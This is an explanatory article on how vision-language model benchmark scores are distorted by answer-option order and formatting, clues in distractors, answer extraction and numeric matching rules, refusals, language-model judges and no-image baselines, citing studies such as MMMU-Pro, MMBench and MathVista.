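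LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, but Cheng and colleagues observed the same general pattern in small versions of two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, with three and four billion parameters. Larger models are probably less affected by answer position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference for certain positions was much weaker in larger text-only models, and that asking a model to think step by step reduced it in almost every case. DatBench's tests of 27 open multimodal models, all with ten billion parameters or fewer, are consistent with this. The weakest models scored 20% to 30% in a single pass and close to zero under rotation, while the strongest models' two scores were nearly equal.

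#### Labels and punctuation

Rotating the options does not control for how a prompt formats them. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around each label and the separator between options, which gave 48 formats with the same meaning. They ran seven multimodal models on five benchmarks, and the rankings often changed between formats even though every run used CircularEval. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision was second from last in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points. On MMBench, the same model stayed in first place, but the lower ranks changed considerably.

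Part of the explanation is the tokeniser, a program that splits text into units before a language model processes it. Some tokenisers merge an opening bracket and the letter A into one unit, so the letter that the model has to produce never appears in the prompt as a separate unit. Models with such tokenisers often did worse in those formats. Gemma-3, whose tokeniser always kept the letter separate, varied least in accuracy.

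Scores for newer and larger models vary less across formats than LLaVA-OneVision's did. On V\*, GPT-5.2 mini and nano each scored about four points higher in their best format than in their worst. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% and beat the 32-billion-parameter version in seven of the 48 formats. If two laboratories use different prompts and publish scores three points apart, the format alone could still explain the difference.

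### What rotation cannot catch

The figure of 0.39% applies to a model that guesses anew in every pass. But a model that always chooses the longest option picks the same one in every rotation. If length is unrelated to correctness, this model passes all four rotations on 25% of items, the same rate as a random guesser in a single pass. If the longest option tends to be correct, it passes more.

One MMMU question shows how a model can infer the answer from the options. A figure labels the five stages of a bacteriophage infection (a virus attacking a bacterium) A to E, and the task is to name each stage. The first option lists attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis, the order in which they happen. The other three options scramble that order. Llama-3-70B, a language model that received no image, wrote that it could not see the figure and correctly chose the option with the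 standard order.

An illustrator is likely to label the stages in sequence, and only one option fits that order. A model that knows some biology will choose that option in every rotation, even though the figure could have labelled the stages in any order and confirming the answer requires looking at it. Adding more scrambled sequences to the list wouldn't prevent this either.

Numeric options can also give the answer away. Suppose a writer turns "How many blocks are there?" into a multiple-choice question by listing the true count, 12, with two smaller and two larger numbers (10, 11, 13 and 14). A model that always chooses the middle value will score 100% on questions written this way without using the image. Shuffling the options changes the letter beside 12, but 12 is still the middle value.

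### From four options to ten

Longer lists of answer options also make guessing less effective. For *MMMU-Pro*, Yue and colleagues first removed questions that text-only models could often answer. Human experts working with GPT-4o then extended most of the remaining questions from four options to ten, and human reviewers checked the result in two rounds. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 64.7% with the original options to 54.0% with the longer lists.

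Yue and colleagues interpret such drops as evidence that models had been guessing from the options and now have to engage more deeply with the content. Some of the drop is plain arithmetic, though. Random choice scored 24.9% on the shorter lists and 12.8% on the longer ones (slightly above 10%, since not every item reached ten options). GPT-4o's chance-corrected scores are therefore

(64.7 − 24.9) ÷ (100 − 24.9) = 53.0%

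(54.0 − 12.8) ÷ (100 − 12.8) = 47.2%

If GPT-4o had still known 53.0% of the answers and guessed the rest from the longer lists, it would have scored 59.0%. So about 5.7 of the 10.7 points it lost, or roughly half, are guessing credit that any model with the same knowledge would lose. The same calculation for three other models gives different shares:

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Corrected, four | Corrected, ten | Lost guessing credit as a share of the drop |
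|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 52% | 48% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 33.7% | 19.4% | 12% | 8% | 75% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost more points than GPT-4o, mainly because it had been guessing more. These shares depend on the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. A model that could narrow any list to the same two options would score 50% on both versions and lose no points.

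The rest of the drop has several possible causes, which cannot be separated using the scores alone. With only three distractors, a model may have been able to find the answer by elimination, which is harder with more distractors. A longer list also gives a model more text to compare. A new distractor might also be defensible as a right answer, although the human reviews were meant to prevent that.

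Yue and colleagues estimated the published human scores for the ten-option version, 73.0% to 85.4%, from the original MMMU results. No people took the new version, so these scores can't be used to measure how much guessing and the answer options add to a score.

### Clues in the options

Guides to writing exam questions have long warned that the right answer may stand out because it is longer or more precise than the wrong ones, or because the wrong ones contain words such as "always" and "never". In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such clues in 7,706 medical questions with images, drawn from six sets that include the health and medicine part of MMMU.

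A simple way to detect clues in the answer options is to give a model only the options, without the question or image. Any accuracy well above chance must then come from the options or from the model's memory of the item. A group of 13 open model configurations averaged 29.7% with the options alone and 62.6% with everything. The chance level differs between the six sets. Wang and colleagues give it for three of them in their main results, where it ranges from about 17% to 25%, so the options alone seem to have given these models a modest advantage.

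The advantage is much larger for a program that learns the patterns in a dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the right answer from the options, features such as their length, and a label for the source of the item. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, against chance of 20%, and 51.7% on questions from the medical journal JAMA, against chance of 25%. The gain on the MMMU questions was smaller. These results show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. A model trained on similar questions might well have learned some of the same patterns.

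When Wang and colleagues also removed the question, leaving only the image and the options, average accuracy was 43.8%, about 14 points higher than with the options alone. A model can get items right this way without cheating. If a scan appears beside a list of four diseases, it is fairly obvious that the task is to name the disease, and the model may recognise it from the scan. But a right answer to such an item is poor evidence that the model understood the question.

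Wang and colleagues edited the options to test whether models use the clues. GPT-5.4 proposed small changes that left the image, the question and the right answer unchanged. For instance, where the right answer was clearly the longest, the edit reduced the difference in length. Seventeen model configurations then answered both versions of each item 20 times.

| Clue removed | Pairs of items | Change in accuracy (points) |
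|---|---|---|
| Right answer longer or more specific | 306 | −6.58 |
| Right answer alone mentions a location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 |
| Distractors with absolute or conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.50 |

In the length experiment, the models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often after the edits and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, so they did not simply become more error-prone. This shift would be expected if length had been guiding their choices, but it is not conclusive, because an edit that lengthens a distractor may also make it more believable. Medical reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits valid.

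The effect on a whole benchmark is likely to be smaller than these figures suggest. The 306 items with a length clue make up 4% of the collection, so a loss of 6.58 points on them lowers the overall score by about a quarter of a point. The true effect may be larger, since Wang and colleagues kept only the items they could edit safely. But length alone can't explain why models do so well on these questions.

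Implausible distractors can matter more, because they may affect every item. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* by replacing the distractors in MMMU questions. Four small models averaged 41.8% with the original human distractors and 46.0% with distractors that GPT-4o wrote from a simple instruction. The images, questions and right answers were identical, so the 4.2-point gap came entirely from the quality of the distractors.

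Zhang and colleagues then built a more elaborate system, AutoConverter, in which several copies of GPT-4o generate distractors based on different kinds of mistake, such as misreading the picture or reasoning incorrectly. Other copies review these, select the hardest and check that only one option is right. Accuracy fell to 40.7%, slightly below the result with distractors written by people. The team used AutoConverter to build VMCBench, a set of 9,018 multiple-choice questions from 20 earlier datasets.

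A lower score can come from faulty distractors rather than better ones. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the step that repairs faulty items, average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, but GPT-4o's rating of the items' correctness also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28 out of 5. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from distractors that were also correct answers.

### The same questions without options

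The most direct way to measure how much answer options add to a score is to remove them. The DatologyAI team did this with AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and had a language model judge whether each free-form reply meant the same as the stored answer. The average accuracy of the 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Weaker models fell most sharply, but even the model with the best multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points.

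Random guessing accounts for only a small part of this gap. With four options per item, correcting for chance lowers 77.6% to about 70%, which still leaves a gap of about 30 points. The models could evidently recognise many answers that they could not produce. For example, a model may not recall the name of a flower part in a diagram, but still pick "stamen" when the other options are insect parts.

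Some of the gap may be an artefact, because a question can become vague without its options. "What does the diagram show?", for example, has many acceptable answers, and the stored one may be more specific than anyone would guess. The judging model can also make mistakes. The DatologyAI team kept questions such as "Which of the following...?" in multiple-choice form, since they make no sense without a list, and used CircularEval for them.

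Zhang and colleagues instead turn open questions into multiple-choice ones, because they consider the marking of free replies too unreliable. More consistent marking does not remove the difference between recognising an answer and producing one, which matters to anyone who plans to use a model on questions that come without answer options. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the two kinds of test rank models quite differently, so the best model on multiple-choice questions may not be the best on open ones.

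## How free-form replies are turned into right and wrong answers

Models often reply in sentences, even when a question asks only for a letter or a number. To score a reply, a program has to find the answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with the stored answer. A fault in any of these steps can change the score without any change in the model.

One of the sample questions that Lu and colleagues use for MathVista asks how many dollars Luca needs for two kinds of candy. The model replies in a full sentence that Luca needs $1.45. Suppose that the stored answer is also 1.45. The reply then goes through four stages:

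| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The model writes a sentence that contains "$1.45" | The reply reaches its length limit before it gives the answer |
| Extraction | The program picks out 1.45 | The program picks out the price of one candy, which came earlier in the reply |
| Normalisation | The program writes the number with two decimal places | The model wrote "145 cents", which becomes 145.00 |
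| Comparison | The program finds that the two numbers are equal | The model rounded to 1.5, and the program requires exact equality |

Whoever runs the test sets the maximum length of a reply. Lu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens (word fragments), or about 200 words, for two older open models and 1,024 tokens for GPT-4. Current models may reason for pages before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues allowed theirs 16,384 tokens. A reply cut off by the limit usually contains no answer and scores zero, so a tight limit lowers the scores of models that explain their reasoning before answering.

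The evaluation in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) ended a reply as soon as the model wrote "Question" or "User". This doesn't affect one-letter replies, but it would cut off a longer reply that used either word.

### Finding the answer in the reply

MME has the simplest extraction rule. Fu and colleagues count a reply as wrong unless it begins with "yes" or "no", and argue that a good model should be able to follow such an easy instruction. The score therefore depends on following instructions as well as on understanding images. MiniGPT-4, an early open model, got all 40 of the text translation questions wrong. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would do that about once in a trillion attempts, and always answering "yes" would get half of them right. MiniGPT-4 most likely failed to begin its replies with either word, in which case its score of zero is almost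 no evidence of whether it could translate.

Liu and colleagues found that many models answered MMBench questions in free text, so they built a two-step extractor. A program first searches the reply for an option letter, using pattern rules. If it finds none, GPT-4 receives the question, the options and the reply, and returns the letter of the option closest in meaning, or "Z" if the reply resembles none of them. The figures below, for models from 2023 and early 2024, come from a single pass through the questions:

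| Model | Replies the rules could parse | Accuracy, rules only | Accuracy, rules and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.8% | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

The second step raised VisualGLM-6B's score by 23.2 points and GPT-4V's by 3.6. Under the rules alone, Qwen-VL-Plus scored below Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V scored below Gemini, but GPT-4's help reversed both orderings.

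Replies that the rules could not parse could still be correct. VisualGLM was right in roughly two thirds of its unparsed replies, slightly more often than in its parsed ones. GPT-4V was right in under half of its unparsed replies, compared with almost 90% of its parsed ones, perhaps partly because the unparsed replies included its refusals. Easily parsed replies also did not mean that a model was capable, since OpenFlamingo v2 was one of the worst models on the benchmark even though the rules could parse more than 99% of its replies.

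GPT-4 also makes mistakes as an extractor. Volunteers picked out the answers by hand in about 420 of the replies that the rules could not parse, and GPT-4 chose the same option in 91.5% of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo managed about 85%. The share of all replies that GPT-4 probably misreads is then

(1 − share the rules can parse) × (1 − agreement with people)

For GPT-4V this is 0.082 × 0.085, or about 0.7%, and for VisualGLM it is 0.352 × 0.085, or about 3%. The calculation assumes that the pattern rules make no mistakes and that GPT-4 reads every model's replies equally accurately. Some misreadings won't change the mark, because the volunteer and GPT-4 may have chosen different wrong options.

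Under CircularEval, though, one misread reply can cause the whole item to be marked wrong. If the errors are independent, about 11% of VisualGLM's four-option items would contain at least one misreading across the four passes, compared with 3% of GPT-4V's. These extraction errors mostly affect the models with the least orderly replies.

MathVista uses GPT-4 to extract the answer from each reply, and the prompt includes five worked examples. In a preliminary study of 200 replies, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 extracted the answer with more than 99.5% accuracy. Taken literally, that means it made no errors, since one error would give exactly 99.5%. Even so, with a sample of 200, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. MMBench's figure is much lower, at 91.5%, but Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on replies that the pattern rules had already failed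 to handle.

If a reply contradicts itself, no extractor can determine which answer was intended. On one MathVista geometry question, Google's chatbot Bard calculated a length of 11 cm and then chose option D, which was 5 cm. Both were wrong because the right answer was 6 cm, but if the stored answer had been D, the reply would have earned full marks despite the calculation.

Extraction also discards the explanation a model gives for its answer. When Lu and colleagues had people check 250 of Bard's replies, about 15% gave a right answer with a partly or wholly wrong explanation.

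### Comparing numbers

MathVista's program converts an extracted number to the format the item requires, such as an integer or a number with two decimal places, and then checks it against the stored answer. The prompt specifies this format, and some questions also specify the unit, which prevents many mismatches.

Exact equality is reasonable for a count. It is harsh on a value estimated from the height of a bar, where a careful person may also be slightly off. ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, therefore accepts a number if its relative error is at most 5%:

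relative error = |reply − stored answer| ÷ |stored answer|

VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding based on videos of rooms, gives partial credit for numeric answers. Its program compares the relative error of each reply with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points, and the score is the share of tolerances that the error falls within. A reply with a relative error of 12% is within eight of the ten and scores 0.8.

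The choice of rule can reverse the verdict on the same reply:

| Case | Stored answer | Reply | Exact, after rounding to the stored format | Within 5% | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rounded too far | 1.45 | 1.5 | Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Blocks miscounted by one | 12 | 13 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong year | 2007 | 1950 | Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| "60%" with the sign removed | 0.6 | 60 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
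| Component of an acceleration | 9 | 8.66 | Right | Right | 1.0 |

A relative tolerance is unsuitable when the answer is a year, because 5% of 2007 is about 100 years. It also can't be computed when the stored answer is zero, because the formula divides by that answer. Partial credit based on closeness suits estimates of distance, but it gives a miscount nearly full marks.

A program must convert percentages and fractions before it can apply any of these rules. Dividing "60%" by 100 gives the right result if the stored answer is 0.6, but the wrong one if the question asked for a percentage and the stored answer is 60. A program that expects a decimal may also fail to read "3/5" as 0.6. Yuan and colleagues list rounding and equivalent mathematical forms among the reasons some benchmark items penalise correct replies.

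The last row of the table shows the opposite fault. A MathVista question gives an acceleration of 10 cm/s² and asks for one component of it, which depends on an angle in the figure. The angle is 25°, so the component is 10 × cos 25° = 9.06, and the stored answer is 9. Bard took the angle to be 30°, then made an arithmetic mistake and answered 7.07. Correct arithmetic would have given 8.66, which rounds to 9 and is within 4% of it, so either rule would have accepted that answer even though the model had misread the figure.

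As in the VQA dataset, some numeric answers in MathVista are easy to guess because certain values are common. Lu and colleagues tested a strategy that always gives the most frequent answer of each type, such as 2 for every integer question. It scored 20.4% on the testmini word problems, which mostly ask for a number. The random baseline, which leaves numeric questions blank, scored 3.8%, and all seven open multimodal models in the comparison scored below 20.4%. The strategy had an unfair advantage on testmini because it took the common values from testmini's own answers. On the separate test set, it still scored 16.3%, compared with 4.5% for the random baseline.

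### When a model declines to answer

When asked to estimate the age gap between two people in a MathVista photograph, Bard replied that it could not yet help with images of people. The stored answer was 7, and the refusal counted as an error. MME and MMBench also count refusals as errors.

Counting refusals as wrong answers can lower a model's rank considerably when the refusals are concentrated in one category. Fu and colleagues confirm that refusals explain GPT-4V's zero on MME's celebrity questions, and report that it also declined some questions about privately owned art. GPT-4V came tenth of 30 models in perception, with 1,409 points. If the celebrity subtask, which it refused because of a privacy policy, is left out for every model, GPT-4V rises to second with the same 1,409 points, behind WeMM with 1,443.

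The effect is smaller on MMBench, where refusals lowered GPT-4V's score by at most about two points. By the same estimate, Gemini Pro Vision lost up to 2.4 points, although it refused in only 1.6% of its attempts. The possible loss exceeds the refusal rate because a single refusal is enough to fail an item under CircularEval.

Counting refusals as errors rewards guessing. Random guessing would have earned GPT-4V about 75 points on the celebrity questions. Leaving refusals out of the calculation has a worse drawback, because a model could then raise its accuracy by declining every difficult question. Reporting separate shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals is more informative. Readers can then treat refusals as failures if they need a model to identify people, or as missing data if they want to know how well it sees.

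### Language models as judges

Open questions are harder to score because exact matching rejects synonyms, such as "bicycle" when the reference answer is "bike". According to *What matters when building vision-language models?*, this problem is less serious in datasets such as TextVQA and DocVQA, where the answer is text that appears in the image.

Zhang and colleagues measured how badly exact matching can fail. They asked 12 models to answer VQA v2 questions in short words or phrases and marked the replies with the dataset's official rules. GPT-4o scored 32%. After people corrected the faulty marks, it scored 88%. Zhang and colleagues then checked that GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with people's and had it mark the replies of all 12 models. The models' ranking under the official rules had almost no relation to their ranking under GPT-4o's marks (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 means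 the same order and 0 means no relation).

A language model that marks replies is called a judge. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has the stored answer, because otherwise it has to solve the problem itself. If it has the stored answer, it only has to decide whether the reply means the same thing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this task answer matching.

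Their tests used text-only questions. For difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, a program can check answers reliably, so Chandak and colleagues could compare other marking methods with known verdicts. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which applies the same correction as the chance-corrected score, but to agreement instead of accuracy:

| Marking method | π |
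|---|---|
| The same questions in multiple-choice form | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the stored answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as judge, with the stored answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the stored answer | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3 was a much worse marker without the stored answer than the small Qwen model was with it, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many. Most of the errors from the multiple-choice form were false positives, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided. On two harder benchmarks with answers in words, the best judges agreed with a human marker about as well as two human markers agreed with each other.

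Open questions also remove the clues that answer options give a model. Those clues are strong in MMMU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the options of half the items, and it picked the right option for 51% of the rest without the question or the image. Testing 17 models with open questions and a judge cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

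Many existing multiple-choice questions do not work as free-form questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only those that were clear without their options and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those left. The researchers did not test whether a model could trick the judge with a vague reply or with several answers at once. Until someone does, they suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the judge.

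#### How reliable judges are on image and video questions

Several 2026 benchmark papers compare their judges' verdicts with people's. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests whether models notice brief events in videos, three annotators marked the same 764 open answers as the judge without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with each annotator on about 97% of the answers, but most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on about 85%. The published figures imply that the judge and each annotator accepted about 100 of the same answers and disagreed on 19 to 25.

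*AQuA* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions about images, reports that human annotators agreed with 98.5% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts on 400 replies. The annotators were shown the verdicts and assessed whether they were correct, which may have inclined them to agree. In *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), which asks about hazards in logistics, the judge agreed with human experts less often, just over 87% of the time on 100 questions. When it marked the same replies three times, with some randomness in its output, its verdicts were the same in just over 93% of cases.

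A judge's errors do not affect all models equally. If a model is right on a share a of the items, and the judge rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, the measured accuracy is

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

If a judge marks 2% of right answers wrong (r) and 5% of wrong answers right (w), a model that is right 20% of the time scores 23.6%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 79.4%. Lenient judging therefore makes models look more alike and inflates scores most on hard benchmarks.

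Some errors have recognisable causes. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared four judges from OpenAI and Google on 250 replies. Their scores correlated at about 0.86 to 0.90, and the disagreements came mostly from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) covers failures that stem from the judge's own knowledge. The judge is supposed to go by the stored answer, but it may overrule that answer if it relies on what it learned in training. A correct reply can then be marked right even when the stored answer is wrong, but the score depends partly on what the judge knows.

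Scores can also shift when the judge changes. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024 to mark the same replies to MM-Vet, a benchmark with long answers. The later version gave scores 6% higher, mainly because it tended to award 1.0 to nearly correct replies that the earlier one gave 0.9. Both versions ranked the 12 models in the same order, but a model marked by the later version could seem better than a rival marked by the earlier one. Companies also withdraw old versions, and then nobody can repeat the original marking. These shifts in scores are one reason Zhang and colleagues prefer multiple choice.

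Changing the judge can also change how the models rank. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, had GPT-5 re-mark the descriptions that four models had written. It concludes that the rankings were stable, but the ranking by average similarity to the reference changed. The original judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, placed the Qwen3-VL model last of the four with 0.9, whereas GPT-5 placed it joint first with 1.5. The two judges largely agreed on the order for the other measure, how much of the reference each description covered.

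Zhang's and Chandak's conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used judges for different tasks. The shift in scores that Zhang and colleagues found came from partial credit for replies to questions whose stored answers averaged 63 words. Chandak and colleagues had judges mark short answers as simply right or wrong, which leaves less room for lenient marking, and found that rankings hardly changed between three judges. They also point out that models with published weights now judge such answers well. A laboratory can keep a copy of such a model indefinitely, which solves the problem of withdrawn versions. When a question has a short, unique answer, a fixed judge given the stored answer probably marks replies better than exact matching does, and this format tests more than multiple choice. The evidence for using judges to grade long descriptions is much weaker.

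### Different toolkits and prompts

Most laboratories use shared software to run these tests. *VLMEvalKit* (2024) describes a widely used toolkit, which Liu and colleagues used for MMBench. The toolkit applies pattern rules first and can then pass replies that the rules could not parse to a language model. This second step is optional, so two laboratories using the same toolkit, model and questions can publish different scores. The MMBench results indicate the size of the difference, which was 0.8 points for Gemini Pro Vision and 23.2 for VisualGLM.

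Researchers often compare a new model with other people's published scores. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025) took its baseline scores from a public leaderboard and adapted the extraction code to each tested model's output format, for example by looking between the tags that some reasoning models put around their final answer. Reusing scores saves a lot of computing, and adapting the code avoids penalising a model for its format. But if the leaderboard's code extracted the older models' answers less reliably than the adapted code extracted the new model's, part of any measured improvement would come from the difference in extraction.

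Yuan and colleagues avoided this by running all 27 of their models themselves. They told every model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, then used one rule-based program to extract the answers for all 18 source benchmarks. This makes the scores comparable, though a model may lose marks for a correct answer that it didn't put in a box. They flagged items for review if the program could extract an answer from fewer than half of the replies.

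Using the same extraction program for every model does not remove the effect of the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues found differences between 48 equivalent ways of laying out the options, and these were not due to models ignoring the instructions. Larger models were not always steadier. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 3.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 and 5.9 points for the 27-billion-parameter version.

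When replies are published, readers can check the marking directly. Recent versions of VLMEvalKit display each reply next to the stored answer and the judge's verdict, so a reader who doubts a score can look through the replies the program marked wrong.

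## Testing a model with the image removed

A tester who knows the chance level and trusts the marking can find out how much of a score a model would earn without seeing anything. The test is to run the benchmark a second time without the images, keeping the items, prompt, model settings and marking program the same. Accuracy on this second run is the no-image score, and the difference between the two runs is the image gain:

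image gain = accuracy with the image − no-image score

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, proposed this difference as a standard measure called "multi-modal gain".

The no-image score, the chance level and the image gain are best read together, because each can mislead on its own. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, an image gain of five points could take a model from 27% to 32%, which means it can hardly answer the questions with or without the images. The same gain could take a model from 85% to 90%, which means it can answer most of the questions without the images. A no-image score is also hard to interpret without the chance level.

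Before starting the test, the tester has to decide how to handle some items. According to Yue and colleagues, 389 MMMU items (3.4%) have images among their answer options, so a model that gets only the text may have only letters to choose from. Many other items have an image in the middle of the question, and the tester has to decide whether to mark where the image was.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

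A sensible model may reply that it can't see an image. A user would want that reply, but the marking program still has to score it. Suppose a model scores 70% with the images. Without them, it declines 40 of 100 four-option questions, answers the other 60 and gets 30 right:

| Treatment of refusals | No-image score | Image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 30% | 40 points |
| Replace each with a random option | 40% on average | 30 points |
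| Leave them out | 50% | 20 points |

When a reply to a multiple-choice question contains no valid answer, MMMU's scoring program picks an option at random, so a model that declined every multiple-choice question would still score at chance on those questions. MathVista counts a refusal as an error, so a model tested without the images can score below chance.

Worked examples in the prompt reduce refusals and keep replies in the right format. The MMStar paper tested 22 language models on the text of six benchmarks, first with the plain question and then with two worked examples before it. Qwen1.5-72B rose from 21.4% to 42.4% on MMMU, where random choice scores 22.1%. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10.1% to 26.8% on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice benchmark, where random choice scores 24.3%. The score without worked examples is a poor measure of what either model could work out from the text.

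A no-image score well below chance suggests that the model isn't answering in a form the scoring program can mark. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with two possible answers about photographs, such as whether one object is to the left of another. GPT-4o scored 65.6 points higher with the photograph than with no image, but only 15.6 points higher than with a grey image. The gains differed because GPT-4o often broke the required answer format when it had no image. Since accuracy with the photograph can't exceed 100%, the 65.6-point gain means GPT-4o scored at most 34.4% without an image, when random guessing would average 50%.

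Replies in an invalid format can also distort scores when the images are included. One model in the same study, a version of Llama from NVIDIA, scored 24% on left-or-right questions with the photographs. Adding a hint that only restated the roles in the question raised its score by 19.5 points, and a hint that swapped the two objects raised it by 16.5. Ma and colleagues attribute part of both gains to fewer invalid replies. Publishing the share of unusable replies in each run would let readers spot such cases.

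### Missing, blank and wrong images

Some multimodal models cannot run without an image. In the MMStar tests, most ran normally without one, but Gemini Pro Vision and CogVLM-Chat worked only with a plain grey image in place of the original. Their no-image scores come from a slightly different test, because they still received an image, which a model can describe as blank.

A third choice is to show a real image that belongs to another question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested each question with four images in turn: the right one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same field (another chest X-ray, for instance) and a wrong one from a different field. They trained ten models to decline in the last three cases. Before training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of those cases, and afterwards in 3% to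 18%. After training, the models no longer failed on black images, and most of the remaining failures were on wrong images from the same field.

Answers are also harder to mark when the model gets a wrong image instead of a black one, since the wrong image may show what the question asks about. Two people who checked a sample of the verdicts disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with an image from the same field, but on only 13 of 140 with a black image.

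Omitting the image is the cleanest way to measure how much the text contributes, because nothing else in the input changes. If many replies are unusable, a run with a grey image is a useful check. Running the model with a wrong image tests instead whether it responds to what the picture shows.

The prompt can also determine whether a model is able to report a problem with the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) measures how often models answer confidently when the image is blank or unrelated. Its basic prompt tells them to answer directly without explanation, and to give only the letter if there are options. A language model then checks the reply for mention of a missing image or signs of uncertainty. A model that follows the prompt on a multiple-choice question can't include either in its reply, so its answer is weak evidence that it failed to detect the problem.

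### Results on MMMU, MathVista and MMBench

MMMU and MathVista both include text-only baselines. Yue and colleagues report that GPT-4, given only the text, scored 34.9% on MMMU's validation items, compared with 56.8% for GPT-4V with the images. On MathVista's testmini items, Lu and colleagues found that three language models scored between 23.5% and 29.2%, depending on the prompt, compared with 17.9% for random choice and 49.9% for GPT-4V. They took the low text-only scores as a sign that models need the images to do well.

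Scores without the image vary widely by type of question, so an average does not describe every type. On MathVista's geometry problems, GPT-4 scored 44.7% without the figures when its prompt included two worked examples, while GPT-4V scored 50.5% with the figures. On word problems, the corresponding scores were 8.6% and 57.5%. On MMMU, text-only GPT-4 scored 53.0% in the humanities and social sciences and 28.5% in business.

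These baselines also compare different models. GPT-4V is not simply GPT-4 with pictures added, since its further training may have changed how it answers questions from text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* made the more direct comparison by running 16 multimodal models with and without images. Five of them appear below, with the no-image score first in each pair:

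| Model | MMMU | MMBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45.1% → 53.6% | 17.6% → 69.6% | 25.4% → 44.7% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 39.4% → 44.4% | 16.7% → 68.1% | 24.5% → 36.0% |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.2 | 41.7% → 49.1% | 23.9% → 82.4% | 24.0% → 47.7% |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 43.6% → 44.8% | 20.5% → 69.2% | 28.4% → 38.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.9% → 34.4% | 19.5% → 65.0% | 20.3% → 23.6% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | about 0% | 17.9% |
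| Average image gain, 16 models | 5.8 points | 50.1 points | 10.8 points |

Adding the images raised GPT-4V's MMMU score by 8.5 points in this test, while figures from the benchmark's designers suggest a gain of 21.9 points. Differences in prompts and marking explain some of the discrepancy, but most of it comes from GPT-4V's higher score without images here. Sphinx-X-MoE gained only 1.2 points from the images.

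MMBench does much better on this test, because models score far higher with its images than without them. One explanation is that most of its questions, such as how many apples a picture contains, can't be answered without the picture. MMBench's rotation rule also contributes to the gain by removing most of the lucky guesses that a model makes without the image. The MMStar paper suggests that the gain indicates an overlap between MMBench and the models' training data, but the first explanation is simpler.

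A small gain from adding the image can be due to a weakness in the model rather than in the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only 3.3 points on MathVista, but InternLM-XComposer2, whose language model is the same size, gained 28.0 on the same questions. On MMMU, none of the 16 models gained more than ten points, which suggests a problem with the questions, or at least a weakness that all these models shared.

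Looking at individual questions helps to rule out luck. In the same paper, eight language models answered the MMMU questions from the text alone, and at least six were right on more than 20% of them. If all eight had guessed independently among four options, that would have happened on about 0.4% of questions. Models from different companies may share biases, but hardly enough to explain a fiftyfold difference.

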